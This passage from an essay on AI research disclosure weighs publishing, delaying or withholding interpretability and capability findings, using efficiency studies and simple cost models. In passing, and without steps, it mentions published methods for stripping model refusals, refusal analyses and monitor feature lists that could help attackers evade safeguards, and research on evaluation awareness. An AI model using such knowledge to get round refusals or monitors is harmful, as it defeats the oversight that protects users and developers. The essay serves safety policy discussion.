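Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to a large training run of 2023 and estimated that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training text contributed 3.7. With about a millionth of that computing power, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would predict over ten years. Small developers may therefore have gained far less from published algorithms than the 3,360-fold estimate implies. But the extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments and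 depends heavily on the curve for LSTMs, which might scale better with more tuning.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives small developers more reason for optimism. It compares the scores of 809 language models on a general knowledge test, accounting for each model's training compute, release date and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The best model late in the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best early one, while methods shared across the field made training only about 7.5 times as efficient.

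Methods mattered more for smaller models. Among major developers, the computing power needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, with shared and proprietary methods contributing about equally. So a small developer may gain a lot from published methods without getting close to the frontier. This is compatible with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, who measured only how well models learned to predict text. Mertens and colleagues also count gains from better data, fine-tuning and a stronger "teacher" model, some of which small developers may get from larger ones.

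The advantage of scale may also result from what researchers choose to study. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate an extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute and min picks the smaller of the two. With A = 100, a developer with T = 10 has a capability of 100 and one with T = 1,000 has 100,000. Doubling A doubles the large developer's capability and does nothing for the small one. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because companies were building ever larger computers. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some university groups already do.

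In the model presented in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), cheaply trained AI systems eventually catch up with the frontier, even if algorithms favour scale. Secrecy could slow them substantially, but they would continue to catch up in the long run as long as developers shared some of their progress.

All these results concern training, but many of the savings from research on model internals come when running a finished model. A small group can then benefit from someone else's training run. The 8-bit method let a university server run a 175-billion-parameter model that the university could not have trained. Such findings may help small groups catch up in the models they can use, even if new training methods leave them further behind in building their own.

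### When disclosure favours attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a more general theory in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019) of whether publishing AI research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent misuse. A publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the knowledge anyway or who cannot absorb and apply it. Attackers gain most when they are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. Defenders also need to absorb the knowledge, and it helps them only if an adequate defence is possible.

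Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the software's maker can fix it and distribute the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI research works the same way. If someone publishes a method for removing a model's refusals, for example, an open-weight developer can improve its next model but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

For capability gains, the question is whether withholding a finding slows AI laboratories more than it hurts safety groups. A simple way to estimate the effect on one group of readers is

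V × u × (1 − r)

where V is the finding's full value to the group, u is the share of that value the group can realise, and r is the chance that it would get the finding anyway. Suppose that a laboratory's use of a finding would do up to 10 units of harm. The laboratory can realise 80% of the finding's value and has an 80% chance of discovering it independently. Withholding it then prevents 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6 units of harm. A small safety group might do up to 4 units of good with it, realise half of that, and have only a 10% chance of discovering it. Withholding it costs 4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.8 units.

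Publishing is therefore slightly better in this example, even though the laboratory can do more with the finding. If the laboratory had a 50% chance of rediscovering it, withholding it would prevent 4 units of harm and be clearly better.

Laboratories would probably rediscover most findings that make their models cheaper. Several teams found outlier activations at about the same time, and three remedies for attention heads that do nothing appeared in 2023. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need computing power to develop and test new algorithms. A small safety group may lack the computing power to repeat work that a frontier laboratory could easily redo.

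AI agents might further raise the chance that others rediscover a withheld finding, at least if it is an easy one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small GPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This suggests that withholding a simple trick achieves little, while a finding that takes unusual insight might stay secret for longer.

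### Trusted readers and closed networks

In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan recommended that researchers first show work that could greatly advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. This lets experienced readers judge the risk before publication, which can't be undone. Sharing the work this way keeps it from most competing developers, but also from students, academics and safety groups without the right contacts.

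Many of the obvious choices for trusted readers work at frontier laboratories. If an early copy reaches the leader's safety team and the finding then spreads within the company, the leader might save two months while the follower saves none. The lead would then grow to eight months, longer than under full publication. How likely the finding is to spread depends on conditions inside the company. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal, one participant suspected that Anthropic's interpretability researchers were under pressure to help with capabilities, while another thought they were largely free to choose their own research.

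In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares proposed a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Small safety groups that joined would get more findings than if each team kept its work to itself. But the network would not stop a laboratory from making the same discovery, and members employed by laboratories would have to keep useful ideas from their own colleagues.

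Secrecy also becomes harder as a network grows. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking a finding in a given year, a network of 20 has an 18% chance of at least one leak that year, and a network of 200 has an 87% chance. But a small network has fewer people to check results and build tools. A commenter on Soares's post also argued that only developers who already worry about safety would hold back. Those who expect no trouble would keep sharing their work and might build the fastest-improving systems.

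### Delay

Delaying publication excludes everyone, but only for a time. It can help when someone can use that time to prepare a defence. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who find a weakness in a deployed model work with its developer to fix it before publishing a detailed analysis.

The timeline model shows how delay might work for capability gains. The example is the earlier finding that helps safety first, with 1 unit of benefit a year from year one and 1.5 units of harm a year from year three. The table compares publishing immediately, delaying publication by a year for everyone, and delaying it by a year for everyone except safety groups. The right-hand column assumes that laboratories discover the finding themselves as soon as the authors could have published it.

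| Policy | Two-year timeline | Five-year timeline | Five-year timeline with rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Delay for everyone | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Safety groups first | +1 | +2.5 | +1 |

Delaying publication for everyone loses the whole benefit on a two-year timeline, because no safety use begins in time. On a five-year timeline, a delay helps only if laboratories don't make the discovery themselves. In all three cases, giving safety groups the finding first does at least as well as publishing it, provided every useful safety group gets a copy. If the groups left out would have provided half the benefit, each result in the bottom row falls by 0.5. Early access is then worse than publication on a two-year timeline or when laboratories rediscover the finding.

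### Withholding code and trained tools

Researchers can also publish a paper but withhold the code or trained autoencoders that would make it easy to use. This mostly excludes people who cannot rebuild them. In the earlier absorption example, raising the difficulty d from 5 to 20 reduced the stronger firm's gain by about 54% and the weaker firm's by about 73%. Frontier laboratories can train their own autoencoders, and outside autoencoders would not fit their private models anyway. Small safety groups often depend on released ones.

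Withholding code is therefore a poor way to slow a race among capable laboratories. It makes more sense when the main worry is misuse by people with little expertise, such as hobbyists who remove a model's safeguards with a ready-made script. Even then, the protection weakens as AI agents get better at turning a written description into working code.

### Choosing narrower questions

Nanda and Casper preferred to address the problem when choosing research, by picking work that would be safe to publish. Work such as Anthropic's on detecting evaluation awareness in models can stay open to everyone, so small safety groups don't lose access to it. These groups may still miss out on general theories that only laboratories are working on.

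Laboratories that want such theories can develop them privately, so safety researchers who avoid the subject would slow them down only if their own work would have made a difference. Researchers may also be unable to tell in advance which questions are safe. One participant in the 2023 debate compared neural network theory to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into one branch for nuclear reactors and another for bombs. Casper suggested that people who do necessary but risky research should not stand to profit from the results.

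### What secrecy costs tool-building

Interpretability tools depend on many small changes by their users. If each change makes a tool 10% better, ten changes make it 2.6 times as good and 30 make it about 17 times as good, so a closed network that produces a third as many changes would end up with a far worse tool. The commenter who compared these tools to cars thought people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine the field as a search for one big insight, which a small group could perhaps reach in private.

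The documented cases support this argument to some extent. Anthropic's fellowship programme built on a public improvement to the J-lens, and later teams improved steering after Wu and colleagues released the data for AxBench. In the J-lens case, however, a frontier laboratory got back a better tool from the public. Small safety groups could use it too, but the laboratory could also apply it to its private models. Openness may therefore help the leader most, while still giving everyone better tools.

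Barez and colleagues argue in their 2026 survey that the possibility of misuse does not justify restricting interpretability research. Advances in understanding complex systems have often helped both attackers and defenders, and openness lets independent researchers repeat experiments and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. But Barez and colleagues also say that researchers should weigh the harm of individual publications and sometimes withhold details, and that developers should test their safeguards against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work. For example, an analysis of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help attackers write requests that avoid the mechanism, and a list of the features a monitor watches could help them evade the monitor.

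This is a good argument against secrecy as a defence against misuse, since a safeguard that fails once people understand it was never very reliable. It is a weaker answer to worries about a race, because a laboratory can use a finding to build stronger models without attacking anyone's safeguards, and no developer can prevent that with a patch.
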